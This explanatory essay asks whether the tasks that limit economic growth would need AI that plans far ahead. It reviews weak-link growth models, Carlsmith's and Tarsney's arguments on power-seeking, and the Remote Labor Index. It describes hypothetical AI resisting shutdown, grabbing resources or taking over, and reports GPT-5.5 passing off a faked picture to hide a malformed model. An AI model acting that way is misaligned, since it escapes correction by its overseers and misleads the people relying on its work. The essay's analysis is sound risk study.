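# Do the economy's bottleneck tasks require AI that plans far ahead and acts strategically?

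## What is a bottleneck task, and why does growth depend on the last ones?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the latest form of automation, the transfer of tasks from people to machines. Economists who study how AI will affect growth usually describe the economy as a list of tasks and ask how output changes as machines take over more of them. A *bottleneck task* is one whose output must keep expanding, or become ever more valuable, for the economy to keep growing. In several recent models, AI raises growth sharply only once machines can do almost all bottleneck tasks, including those hardest to automate.

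AI safety research attributes much of the danger from AI to systems that plan over long periods and understand how power works. If the last bottleneck tasks require long-range strategy, nobody can get the faster growth without building such systems. But the growth might come without them if the tasks mostly require dexterity or local knowledge.

There is little sign that past technologies caused a jump in growth. Average income per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year since 1870, a period that included electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the microchip. In an essay summarized in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Taylor, 2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that people now have on their desks roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s; they are not 100 million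 times more productive.

### Production as a chain of tasks

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, attributes the gap to weak links, which are tasks that complement one another so strongly that the scarcest one limits total output. Jones adds that weak links may bring some risks forward even while they delay the benefits. In a May 2026 talk with the same title, Jones uses the iPhone as an example. Someone has to design, manufacture, market and sell the phone and look after the customers, and failure at any step can destroy much of the value of the others. If the company had unlimited free design work, its phones would improve, but it could sell no more of them than its factories could make. Extra design work would soon be worth almost nothing, while extra factory capacity would be worth a great deal. Michael Kremer formalized this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the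 rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a growth model on the same logic. Leaving out a term for general productivity, total output Y combines the outputs Yᵢ of all the tasks in this way:

Y = ( Σ αᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

Here αᵢ is the weight of task i, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below one. The inner exponent is then negative, so a task with enormous output adds a term close to zero to the sum. Abundance in one task therefore only removes that task's drag on total output.

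With two tasks of equal weight and σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to Y = 1 / (0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂). When both tasks produce 1, total output is 1. If the first task produces 10 and the second still produces 1, total output rises to 1.82. If the first produces 100, total output reaches 1.98. Even with an infinite amount of the first task, total output can't exceed 2 unless the second improves.

Within any single task, by contrast, people and machines are perfect substitutes. A firm uses whichever is cheaper, so it automates a task when the cost of using machines falls to the cost of using people. Because the two cost the same at that point, the gain comes only afterwards, as machines improve quickly and people slowly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American business had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks already automated, it would have lost 87% of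 its later growth in productivity (output beyond what more labor and capital explain).

### What automating part of the economy adds

How much richer would an economy become if machines did some fixed set of tasks with infinite productivity? Let s be the share of total costs that now goes to those tasks. Their term in the sum falls to zero, and only the other tasks remain. In competitive markets the spending share of those other tasks, 1 − s, shows how tightly they bind. Substituting it into the production function gives Jones and Tonetti's result:

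new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so infinite free software would raise output by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and about 1% at σ = 0.3. Cognitive work that a person could do remotely with a computer makes up a much larger share. Jones and Tonetti assume it accounts for half of all pay, or a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in that work would multiply output by 1.5 to the power 0.43, a gain of about 19%, though they report 18%. They apply the same formula to a world where machines do 95% of tasks with infinite productivity, and output there rises to about 3.6 times its old level.

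Factor by which output rises when a given share of costs becomes free:

| Share of costs automated | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 |

The answers depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti start from studies that put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor across the economy between about 0.3 and 0.7. Firms in those studies could also change which tasks they automated, which makes substitution look easier, so the true σ should be lower. Evidence from computers also suggests that σ is below one. When it is, an input that becomes much more abundant should earn a smaller share of income. Information technology's share of private business income rose from about 3.7% before the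 dot-com boom to 4.3% at its height and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power multiplied many times over.

This is decent evidence for the direction but weak evidence for the exact number. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 as their baseline in slides from January 2026 and had moved to 0.3 by March. Taylor reports that the published essay gives a 19% rise in GDP from replacing half of all economic inputs, which matches the formula at 0.2. Moving from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the gain from automating a third of the economy from 50% to 11%.

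A single σ for the whole economy may also hide a bottleneck. A forum post, *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, responds to an argument that easy substitution between remote and non-remote work would let AI produce very large growth. The post argues that today's aggregate elasticity cannot establish whether a bottleneck exists. Most pairs of tasks might substitute for each other easily while one task, small in today's statistics, has no substitute, and the average would still suggest that substitution is easy.

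The formula has another limitation, which works in the opposite direction. It holds the inputs to the other tasks fixed, so an accountant whose work is automated does not move to another task. If all the released workers and capital moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as those already at work, the exponent would be 1/(1−σ), which Jones and Tonetti derive elsewhere for labor concentrating on fewer tasks. At σ = 0.3, automating a third of the economy would then raise output by about 78%, and automating 95% would multiply it by about 72. These figures are upper limits, because workers cannot switch occupations immediately. Still, we can be much less sure that the gain is small than that it is finite.

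### What changes when machines can do everything

Every entry in the table is a one-time rise in the level of output, after which growth returns to the pace the remaining tasks allow. The gains also increase steeply toward the bottom of the table. At σ = 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold over the first 95% of costs and doubles again over the next four percentage points. As the share approaches 100%, the gain grows without limit.

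Jones and Tonetti extend this to the long run with a model in which machines also help produce new ideas, which in turn improve the machines. They describe three possible outcomes. In one, people always do some of the tasks, perhaps 5%. Machine work becomes so cheap that almost all spending goes to the human tasks, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease, and growth falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. They assume this rate is 0.5% a year, well below today's growth.

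In the opposite ending, machines do every task. Output then depends on the stock of machines and their productivity, and part of each year's output goes into building more machines. No slow human input holds the process back, so growth speeds up without limit, and mathematically income becomes infinite at a definite date. That date marks the point at which something outside the model would have to intervene, and the infinity is not a literal prediction. In a third case, between these two, people always do some tasks, but the range of those tasks shrinks toward nothing, and the outcome depends on how fast machines improve.

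To estimate when these endings would arrive, Jones and Tonetti ran the model with two speeds of machine improvement. The slower run continues the trend in American private business since 1950, where machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. In this run, the three endings are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so people would not be able to tell from growth statistics which one was coming.

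The faster run assumes that machines everywhere improve as they have in computer manufacturing, where the gap was 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

In this faster run, growth explodes even in the intermediate case, where some human task always remains. "The last ones" therefore refers to the remaining human tasks as a group. Growth can explode without the final task ever being automated, as long as the human part of the economy keeps shrinking toward zero. Jones writes in the essay that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links". But a permanent human remainder of 3% is enough to prevent the explosion in either run.

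The figures have changed with each version. In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft, output was 19% above trend by 2060, compared with 13% in the March draft. In a May talk, Jones included a newer version of the faster run, called "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth rises to 4.7%, then 7.3%, then 13.0%. The blogger Bayesian Investor, writing in July about what appears to be a later draft, dates the 13% growth to 2040 and gives σ as 0.2. Growth rates in the slower run were only about a tenth of a percentage point higher in May than in March.

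To estimate how quickly machines take over tasks from people, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each industry's essential tasks and judge which ones machines performed in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic", and it deserves particular caution. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The dates are therefore best read as illustrations. The difference between people permanently keeping some tasks and machines eventually taking over all of them follows from the structure of the model, whatever the rate of automation.

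### Which tasks are bottlenecks?

The Jones and Tonetti model assumes that σ is below one, which makes every task essential and therefore a bottleneck. This assumption simplifies the algebra but is implausible for a real economy, where growth is unlikely to stop because there aren't more wedding photographers. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) starts from a more general production function that allows for both bottleneck and non-bottleneck work.

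A type of work is a bottleneck if, on every possible path along which total output grows without bound, either the quantity of that work or the value of one more unit of it also grows without bound. Work is *supplementary* if output can grow without bound on at least one path while both stay bounded. Restrepo's candidates for bottlenecks include energy production, logistics, the upkeep of infrastructure, science, decision making and national security. Arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and judicial work may be supplementary, and Restrepo suspects that academic economics may be too. People would value such work and might miss it, but the economy could keep growing with a fixed amount of it.

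Restrepo then proves that all bottleneck work is eventually automated, while some supplementary work may stay with people. For this proof, Restrepo assumes that computing power grows without limit and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, defined as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computation. The definition covers physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines, and interpersonal work such as therapy, where enough computation is supposed to make up for the absence of a person.

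Suppose, given these assumptions, that AI systems specialized in some bottleneck tasks and left others entirely to people. The output of the AI tasks would keep growing with the supply of computation, while the output of the human tasks would stay fixed, because the number of people and their skills are fixed. At some point, moving computation to the human tasks would yield more than adding it to the AI tasks, whose output would already be abundant. The only work that can escape this pressure to automate is supplementary work, meaning work whose value stays bounded.

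People may still do bottleneck work alongside AI systems, with wages that reflect the computation they save, but growth no longer depends on them. In Restrepo's model, output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power, and labor's share of income falls toward zero. Growth doesn't explode because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas in the Jones and Tonetti model higher output funds more machines and ideas.

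The theorem does not address timing, and it cannot show that AI will be able to do any particular task, because it assumes that ability. But it implies that once AI can do a bottleneck task at all, the rewards for handing the task over grow with the rest of the economy, which is a reason to expect pressure to do so.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's chapter, show that growth does not need so strong a premise. They give athletes as a counterexample to it, because spectators pay partly to see humans struggle, and it is hard to say what amount of computation would be equivalent to that. Unbounded growth would still be possible if AI could do every task in some subset with finite computation, and if total output could grow indefinitely as the output of those tasks did. They also describe an economy in which growing the output of any single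 task is enough, because the value of an extra unit of every other task stays bounded.

A machine that could do everything a person does would satisfy this condition, but so might a collection of systems that together covered only a sufficient set of tasks. Neither the theorem nor the comment establishes how small that set could be in a real economy.

### Hard to automate, and essential

Which tasks machines will master last is a separate question from which tasks hold growth back until machines master them. A *residual task* is one that people still do because AI and machines cannot yet do it well or cheaply enough. Cost alone can keep a task residual for a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, in which employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

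A residual task is not necessarily a bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include professional sport and rewiring old buildings. The economy can grow even if no machine ever plays professional football. But if machines can never install wiring, every new factory and power station has to wait for an electrician, and the supply of electricians may limit how fast much else can grow. Some bottleneck tasks are also no longer residual. An economy cannot grow without food, but in rich countries combine harvesters took over threshing long ago.

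Whether faster growth requires strategic AI depends only on the bottleneck tasks that require planning far ahead and acting strategically. The fact that a job takes years of planning settles little if the economy could expand without more of that job, and a bottleneck that existing machines already handle requires nothing new from AI. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb reach a related conclusion about employment, in an abstract that Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) reproduces. Common measures of a job's exposure to AI average over its tasks, and Gans and Goldfarb argue that when tasks are complements, these averages overstate how many workers AI will displace. The effect on workers depends on where the bottlenecks are, and partial automation can even raise the pay of people who work on them.

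The boundary between bottleneck and supplementary work can also shift, and Restrepo expects it to depend on future preferences and the available alternatives. Thompson and colleagues note that people spend more of their income on health care, education and entertainment as they grow richer, which Restrepo's production function does not allow for. Work that looks supplementary now could later take up much of people's spending. Whether it then held back growth would depend partly on what people counted as growth.

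Many people who work on AI expect far faster growth than any of these models produce. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to the weight that economists give to weak links. The blogger Bayesian Investor challenges the models most directly, arguing that whether σ is 0.2 or 0.5 stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. Growth then depends on the rate of automation and on when general-purpose robots arrive. The blogger expects such robots around the end of this decade and growth of at least 30% by 2040, and thinks that some care work or sport may stay human but that no work essential to growth will.

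The objection is largely right about the algebra. In the Jones and Tonetti model, σ slows growth because slow human work limits the gains from fast machines, and that limit disappears when no task depends on people. The objection also identifies a gap in the evidence. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, so they can show little about how general-purpose AI affects the pace of automation. The forecast is much more speculative because it assumes that rapid progress on cognitive tests will extend to physical work.

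Bayesian Investor also expects weak links to persist after 2030, mostly as limits on energy. These scarce inputs would also be complements to everything else, and how much they held back output would again depend on how easily the economy could substitute for them. The Jones and Tonetti model cannot represent such limits because its only inputs are capital and labor. Thompson and colleagues name rare earth minerals, space and energy as scarce inputs that could slow growth even after AGI. Relaxing those limits means opening mines and building power stations and transmission lines, which is work that people or machines must do.

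## Which properties of an AI system are thought to make misalignment dangerous?

*Misalignment* is competent behavior that designers did not intend and that arises from a system's objectives, not from error. Machines that open mines or build power stations could also fail in ordinary ways, such as a crane dropping its load or a planning program misjudging how much cement a dam needs. Carlsmith (2021) illustrates the difference in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by contrasting an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who steals money from the company.

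Most misaligned behavior would not threaten society as a whole. Carlsmith imagines a program that runs an electricity grid and should supply two towns, but supplies only one during certain storms because its objectives are flawed. People in the other town might suffer badly, but engineers could still correct the program because it does nothing to stop them. It would be far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted attempts to remove it. Both would be *power-seeking*, active efforts by a system to gain or keep influence or resources in ways its designers did not intend. AI can do great harm without power-seeking, for instance in the hands of criminals, but Carlsmith considers power-seeking the most likely way for unintended AI behavior to permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith's rough personal estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe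 by 2070 was about 5% in the original report and more than 10% in a note added in 2022.

### Capability, planning and strategic awareness

The argument concerns systems that meet three conditions at once. A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, war or politics. The system need not match people at everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together.

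*Agentic planning* means choosing actions by using a model of the world to predict which of them will serve an objective. People do this when they plan a trip from New York to San Francisco and then take it. AlphaGo, the superhuman Go program, does it when it searches for moves that lead toward a win. Carlsmith thinks various self-driving cars qualify too. A thermostat does not qualify, because it keeps a room at a steady temperature without planning. In 2021, AlphaStar followed complex strategies in the video game StarCraft and the language model GPT-3 predicted human text, but nobody could tell from their behavior whether they were weighing the later consequences of what they did. Carlsmith later pointed out that a system can produce a plan without agentic planning, since a language model may write a decent business plan on request without choosing its words for the effects they will have.

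*Strategic awareness* means planning with a model of the world good enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo fails despite its superhuman play, because it models only the Go board. Self-driving cars probably fail too, since they seem to combine a simple route map with short-term traffic predictions. A language model that knew a great deal about power would pass only if it used that knowledge to plan.

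All of this comes in degrees, and Carlsmith names muddled abstractions as one of the likeliest ways for the argument to mislead.

### Why power helps with almost any objective

Suppose a company gives a planning system the objective of bringing a copper mine into production. The system compares plans by predicting their outcomes. Money, computing power and influence over officials make more plans possible, and adding options never makes the best one worse. Being switched off rules out every plan that requires the system to keep working. A planner with strategic awareness can take these facts into account, so other things equal, it will rate a plan that gains resources or avoids shutdown above one that does not.

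The same reasoning would apply to goals unrelated to copper, such as curing a disease or winning an election, and it doesn't require malice or a built-in desire for power. Researchers call this pattern *instrumental convergence* because many different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. Besides resources and survival, these intermediate goals usually include better technology, improved reasoning, and protecting the system's current objectives from change.

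A simple version of this behavior appeared when OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to take control of the blocks and use them as barricades. When the seekers learned to use a ramp to get past the barricades, the hiders learned to lock the ramp away first. This shows that training can produce resource-gathering that nobody directly rewarded. It is weaker evidence about advanced systems, because nobody was trying to discourage the behavior and the players may not have planned in any strong sense.

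Carlsmith limits the claim to planners with flawed objectives, since a good objective can specify which ways of gaining influence are acceptable. Even some of these planners may be exceptions, as training might produce a system that plans strategically but never considers seeking power. Carlsmith would welcome this but suspects it is hard to achieve, because the system would have to keep overlooking a strategy that is useful according to its own model of the world.

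One objection is that most people do not devote their lives to gaining power. Carlsmith replies that for most of them, the likely gain would not justify the effort. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check, for example, even though few try to start a billion-dollar company.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, puts the idea in mathematical form by treating the system's final goal as unknown. The system moves through a decision tree, where its own choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. Each strategy it could follow gives a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities for those outcomes. If L(t) is the set of lotteries available from point t in the tree, and u(l) is the expected utility of lottery l, then the value of reaching t is

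u(t) = max { u(l) : l ∈ L(t) }

If point B offers every lottery available from point A, and may offer better ones, then a system's best expected outcome from B is at least as good as from A, whatever its final goal.

In real choices, one set of options rarely contains the other. One plan might bring the mining system more money, for example, and another more time. Tarsney proves that no convergent instrumental goal, including power, can rank every pair of options a system might face. When power doesn't rank the options, we can't predict the system's choice from the fact that power is generally useful unless we know more about its goals. That fact is more predictive for a system with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

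Other philosophers are more doubtful. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading formal results face five challenges. Tarsney also finds that these results depend on fairly specific assumptions, such as that the system maximizes a sum of rewards collected over time. Dmitri Gallow, whose work Tarsney discusses, accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them.

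In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith judged the earlier account too vague. He argues that some incentive to seek power is not enough to make an AI do so, because seeking power has to be its best option overall. He compares the AI to an employee who could hack her company's payment system, with a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million and then living as a fugitive. Her decision depends on how much she likes her current life, how much she wants the money, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught.

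The same four considerations apply to an AI system. If it could take over the world easily and by many routes, the risk of failure would hardly matter, and it could probably find a route that avoided anything it was averse to doing. Even a slight preference for power might then be enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith thinks the case is much less clear for a system without such an advantage, which fits Tarsney's result. The argument that AI systems would seek power is therefore strongest for systems that are already extremely powerful, and considerably weaker for a capable system among many others.

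### Five meanings of "long-horizon agency"

The 2021 definition does not require long-term goals. Carlsmith explicitly allows planners whose objectives are short-term or change with circumstances. A system might plan only when someone gives it a task, and have no objective between tasks.

The 2025 essay adds the requirement that the outcomes a system pursues lie far enough ahead for it to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help, while one helping a company grow over five years has much more time. Carlsmith suggests more than a month as a working assumption, but the threshold depends on speed, and an extremely capable system might do a lot of harm in less time.

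People who discuss this risk often talk about "long-horizon agents". The phrase can refer to at least five properties, each of which can occur without the others.

| Property | What it means | A system that has it without the others |
|---|---|---|
| Long task horizon | The task takes a skilled person a long time, from start to a result that can be judged | A program that translates a thousand-page novel sentence by sentence |
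| Long goal horizon | The system chooses its actions for outcomes that lie far ahead | A forestry program that uses a hand-written growth formula to recommend the planting plan with the most timber in 60 years |
| Training on distant outcomes | Feedback during training depends on results that come much later | A fixed formula for scoring loan applications, based on whether past borrowers repaid over 20 years |
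| Strategic awareness | The system plans with a model of what gaining or losing power would bring | A negotiator's aid that understands everyone's bargaining power, its own included, but plans only the next reply for a person to approve |
| Freedom to act unsupervised | Nobody approves individual actions | A thermostat that runs a building's heating for years |

The forestry program's calculations cover the next six decades, but it poses no threat of this kind because it models only trees. The translation program does work that would take a person many months, but it needs no objective beyond translating the current sentence.

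A bottleneck task such as building a power station has a long task horizon, but instrumental convergence depends on whether the system doing the work has strategic awareness and a goal horizon long enough to make power worth acquiring. Carlsmith thinks that reinforcement learning (training by reward) on tasks with many sequential steps is likely to produce longer-term objectives by default, though checking for them may be easier than checking for other flaws. Distant goals could also arise without long tasks. In the later essay, Carlsmith raises the possibility that a system that learned to be harmless in short conversations might take harmlessness to include avoiding harm in the far future.

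*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead divides agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances, because they are completely paralyzed. *Goal-directedness* is preferring some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. *Intelligence* covers knowledge, learning and reasoning.

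Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act in the world) to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their proposed question-answering system, Scientist AI, removes goals and restricts affordances. Limiting intelligence to one field can also help. A driving system pursues goals and acts in the world, but it probably knows too little about anything else to escape human control. They add that several narrow systems with complementary skills might still collude.

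This scheme puts advanced capability and strategic awareness under intelligence, and treats agentic planning as a combination of goal-directedness and some intelligence. None of the three conditions of 2021 corresponds to affordances, and a system that can only answer questions may still count as an agent under them. The newer scheme makes it easier to see how supervision could reduce the danger, since a company can restrict what a system does regardless of its knowledge. But the restriction would have to be tight. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone can now lead an organization entirely remotely, so a system confined to the internet could still do a great deal. Even a system in a sealed test environment can influence the people who operate it.

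The two accounts also differ slightly on whether a system's goals must persist. Bengio and colleagues hold that a goal-directed system must keep some lasting record of what it values, whereas Carlsmith does not require objectives to stay constant. The accounts largely agree on the role of long-term planning. Bengio and colleagues expect any plan to take control of humanity to be complex and slow, which would make systems that can plan far ahead especially dangerous.

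### Why developers might build them anyway

An automated economy might not need AI systems with agentic planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith notes that translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require either, at least at the levels of performance machines had reached by 2021. Specialized systems may need less of both, and developers who fear the risk of misalignment could choose other designs.

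Carlsmith nevertheless gives three reasons to expect strategically aware planners. One is that they would be useful. Selling a new product, running an experiment or winning a war means steering a complicated and unfamiliar situation toward a particular result, often with little room for trial and error. Planning with a model of the world is a powerful, general way to do that, and dealing with other people requires some understanding of what they want and can do.

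Available techniques may also produce such systems even when a task does not require them. Developers might find it cheaper to train one general planner that picks up new tasks quickly than to automate each task separately. Training on huge amounts of internet text also makes it hard to prevent a system from learning about its strategic situation. Carlsmith compares this to a world in which the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, so manufacturers have an incentive to produce them even if customers would pay just as much for fireproof ones.

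Finally, planning and strategic awareness might arise as a by-product of making AI systems more sophisticated. A system trained only to predict text could learn to plan internally if planning improved its predictions, and its developers might not notice. Separate systems could also interact in ways that amount to planning, even if nobody designed them to.

Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness. If strategically aware planners had no special advantage at the tasks we want done, that would be "a substantial source of comfort". Usefulness is also the easiest reason to test against a list of bottleneck tasks. Finding that none of those tasks needed a strategic planner would remove the main incentive to build one, although cheaper training methods or accident could still produce one. A task that needed strategic planning might not need a single strategic planner, since Carlsmith imagines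 a group of limited systems jointly doing a chief executive's planning.

In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for systems that optimize over an unlimited future, and thinks many valuable tasks are too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile. Carlsmith also thinks that AI agents at the time already made plans, acted on them and pursued outcomes in the world, at least weakly. It was harder to judge whether they looked far enough ahead or ever considered seeking power.

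Carlsmith also warns against inferring what a machine needs from how people work. Carlsmith's impression is that claims of the form "humans do X using Y, so AI will need Y" have a poor record. By 2021, machines could, to some degree, write complex code, play StarCraft well and drive. One might have expected the first two to require high-level planning and driving to require a broad understanding of the world. But it was unclear whether the coding and gaming systems planned, and the cars had little understanding of anything beyond the road.

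That impression comes from a few cases, and doing the same tasks better might still require more planning. But it weakens any simple inference from how humans do these jobs to how AI must do them. Managers and scientists plan years ahead partly because people can't do the work any other way, and a machine may be able to do it without planning that far ahead.

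## Which tasks remain hard to automate, and how much of that work is physical?

Managers and scientists do only part of the work that is not yet automated. Jones and Tonetti name five tasks that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades, and only one of them, negotiating a delicate business deal, is mainly office work. The others are looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a building during renovation, teaching a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Restrepo's candidates for bottleneck work are much broader, such as energy production and logistics.

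Jones and Tonetti chose tasks that look hard to automate, while Restrepo chose work that growth seems to depend on. The table below rates how much each task needs four abilities. Dexterity means handling objects in places that vary, and judgment means choosing well when no rule settles the matter. Coordination means adjusting one's actions to other people's. Open-ended planning means working toward a result when nobody has specified the steps or the exact end point. The task names come from the two papers, but the ratings are this author's own.

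| Task | Named by | Dexterity | Judgment | Coordination | Open-ended planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia care at night | Jones and Tonetti | A lot | A lot | Some | Little |
| Rewiring a renovated building | Jones and Tonetti | A lot | Some | Some | Little |
| Kindergarten class | Jones and Tonetti | Some | A lot | A lot | Some |
| Delicate business deal | Jones and Tonetti | Little | A lot | A lot | A lot |
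| Professional sport | Jones and Tonetti | A lot | Some | A lot | Little |
| Food and shelter | Restrepo | A lot | Some | Some | Little |
| Energy production | Restrepo | A lot | Some | A lot | Some |
| Upkeep of infrastructure | Restrepo | A lot | Some | Some | Little |
| Science | Restrepo | Some | A lot | Some | A lot |
| Decision making | Restrepo | Little | A lot | A lot | A lot |
| Logistics and delivery | Restrepo | A lot | Little | A lot | Little |
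| National security and policing | Restrepo | Some | A lot | A lot | A lot |

Seven of the table's twelve entries need a lot of dexterity and four need a lot of open-ended planning, but none needs a lot of both. This is partly because of how the table divides work into categories. Energy production includes both repairing a turbine and choosing the site of a power station that will open in ten years, but the table puts most of the site selection under decision making. Still, rewiring is the clearest case of a task that is both hard to automate and essential to growth, and it is mostly skilled manual work.

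### What a database of occupations shows

Twelve examples can't show how common each kind of work is. Economists usually measure that with O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation. In the best-known attempt to rate all of O*NET, Eloundou and colleagues (2023) estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. Rival measures agree least about the occupations most exposed to AI. In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) attribute this disagreement to scores that combine separate obstacles to automation. For example, sorting recycling by hand takes little thought but is hard for a robot, while drafting a legal brief takes a lot of thought and no physical skill.

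The two researchers split O*NET's 18,796 tasks into 23,850 smaller activities across 923 occupations. For example, they separated the task of diagnosing and repairing a heating system into the reasoning needed for the diagnosis and the physical work of the repair. Three language models from different companies then rated every activity from 0 to 4 on cognitive complexity, physical difficulty and regulatory restrictions. The ratings were based on what it would take for AI to at least halve the time a worker spends on the activity. Where the models disagreed, the researchers gave each one the others' reasoning, had it rate the activity again, and used the majority rating.

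Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga weighted the results by the number of people in each occupation and the time they spend on each activity. Grouping their cognitive levels into three columns gives these shares of American labor time:

| Physical demand | Self-evident or procedural | Judgment in context | Specialist or original thinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (purely digital) | 16.8% | 27.9% | 4.1% | 48.9% |
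| Sensing or moving around | 4.9% | 8.7% | 1.2% | 14.8% |
| Handling objects in a controlled setting | 14.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Handling objects in an unpredictable setting | 14.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 19.5% |
| Fast action where a five-second pause means failure | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Work that involves handling things takes up 36.3% of labor time. (The paper's text gives 31.6%, which does not match its table.) About four-fifths of that time goes to activities the models rated as self-evident or procedural, and only about 3% to activities that need a specialist's thinking. In purely digital work, specialist or original thinking takes up about 8% of the time. So most of the work that needs better robots before it can be automated does not seem intellectually demanding, at least as O*NET describes it.

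Regulation limits the use of AI in only about a fifth of labor time, with professional standards or liability affecting 11.5% and statutes another 8.0%. Acts that by definition need a person, such as giving sworn testimony or sentencing a defendant, take up 0.1% of labor time. Restrepo lists judicial work as possibly supplementary, so growth may not depend on the work that the law reserves for people longest.

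There are several reasons to be cautious about these figures. Halving the time a worker spends on a task is much easier than doing without the worker. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga find that 40.2% of labor time is digital, free of serious regulatory barriers and within AI's cognitive reach, but they describe this share as reachable now in one passage and about a year away in another. They also cite a study of how people use Anthropic's Claude, which found that Claude covered 33% of computing and mathematical tasks, although 94% were feasible in theory.

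The ratings are also uncertain. In three repeated runs on a sample of 420 activities, final ratings of cognitive complexity agreed about 86% of the time. Language models learn about occupations from text rather than practice, and O*NET is often out of date. For example, it still lists darkroom film development among photographers' skills.

None of the three scales measures how far ahead a worker has to plan, which is the biggest gap for the question of strategic AI. A procedure can take five minutes or five months. Labor time is also a poor guide to bottlenecks, since an activity that takes up 0.1% of working hours could hold back everything else.

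### What AI gets wrong in paid computer work

The Remote Labor Index provides a check on ratings of what AI might do by testing AI on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and software. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Three evaluators compare each AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether the AI's work is at least as good. Scale Labs, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety, reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators.

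When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system passed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, by July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Each system had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticized drafts before submission. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the best score is probably higher now.

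Many of the failures are due to poor-quality work. When asked to redesign an engagement ring, Fable 5 made a much better model than earlier systems had, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 built a malformed model of a bathroom, then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. According to a reader's comment under an article by the research group Epoch AI, 45.6% of failures on the index fell below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

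AI systems are also poor at noticing such problems. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety calibrated on older models passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which takes the skill with graphical software that the AI workers lack.

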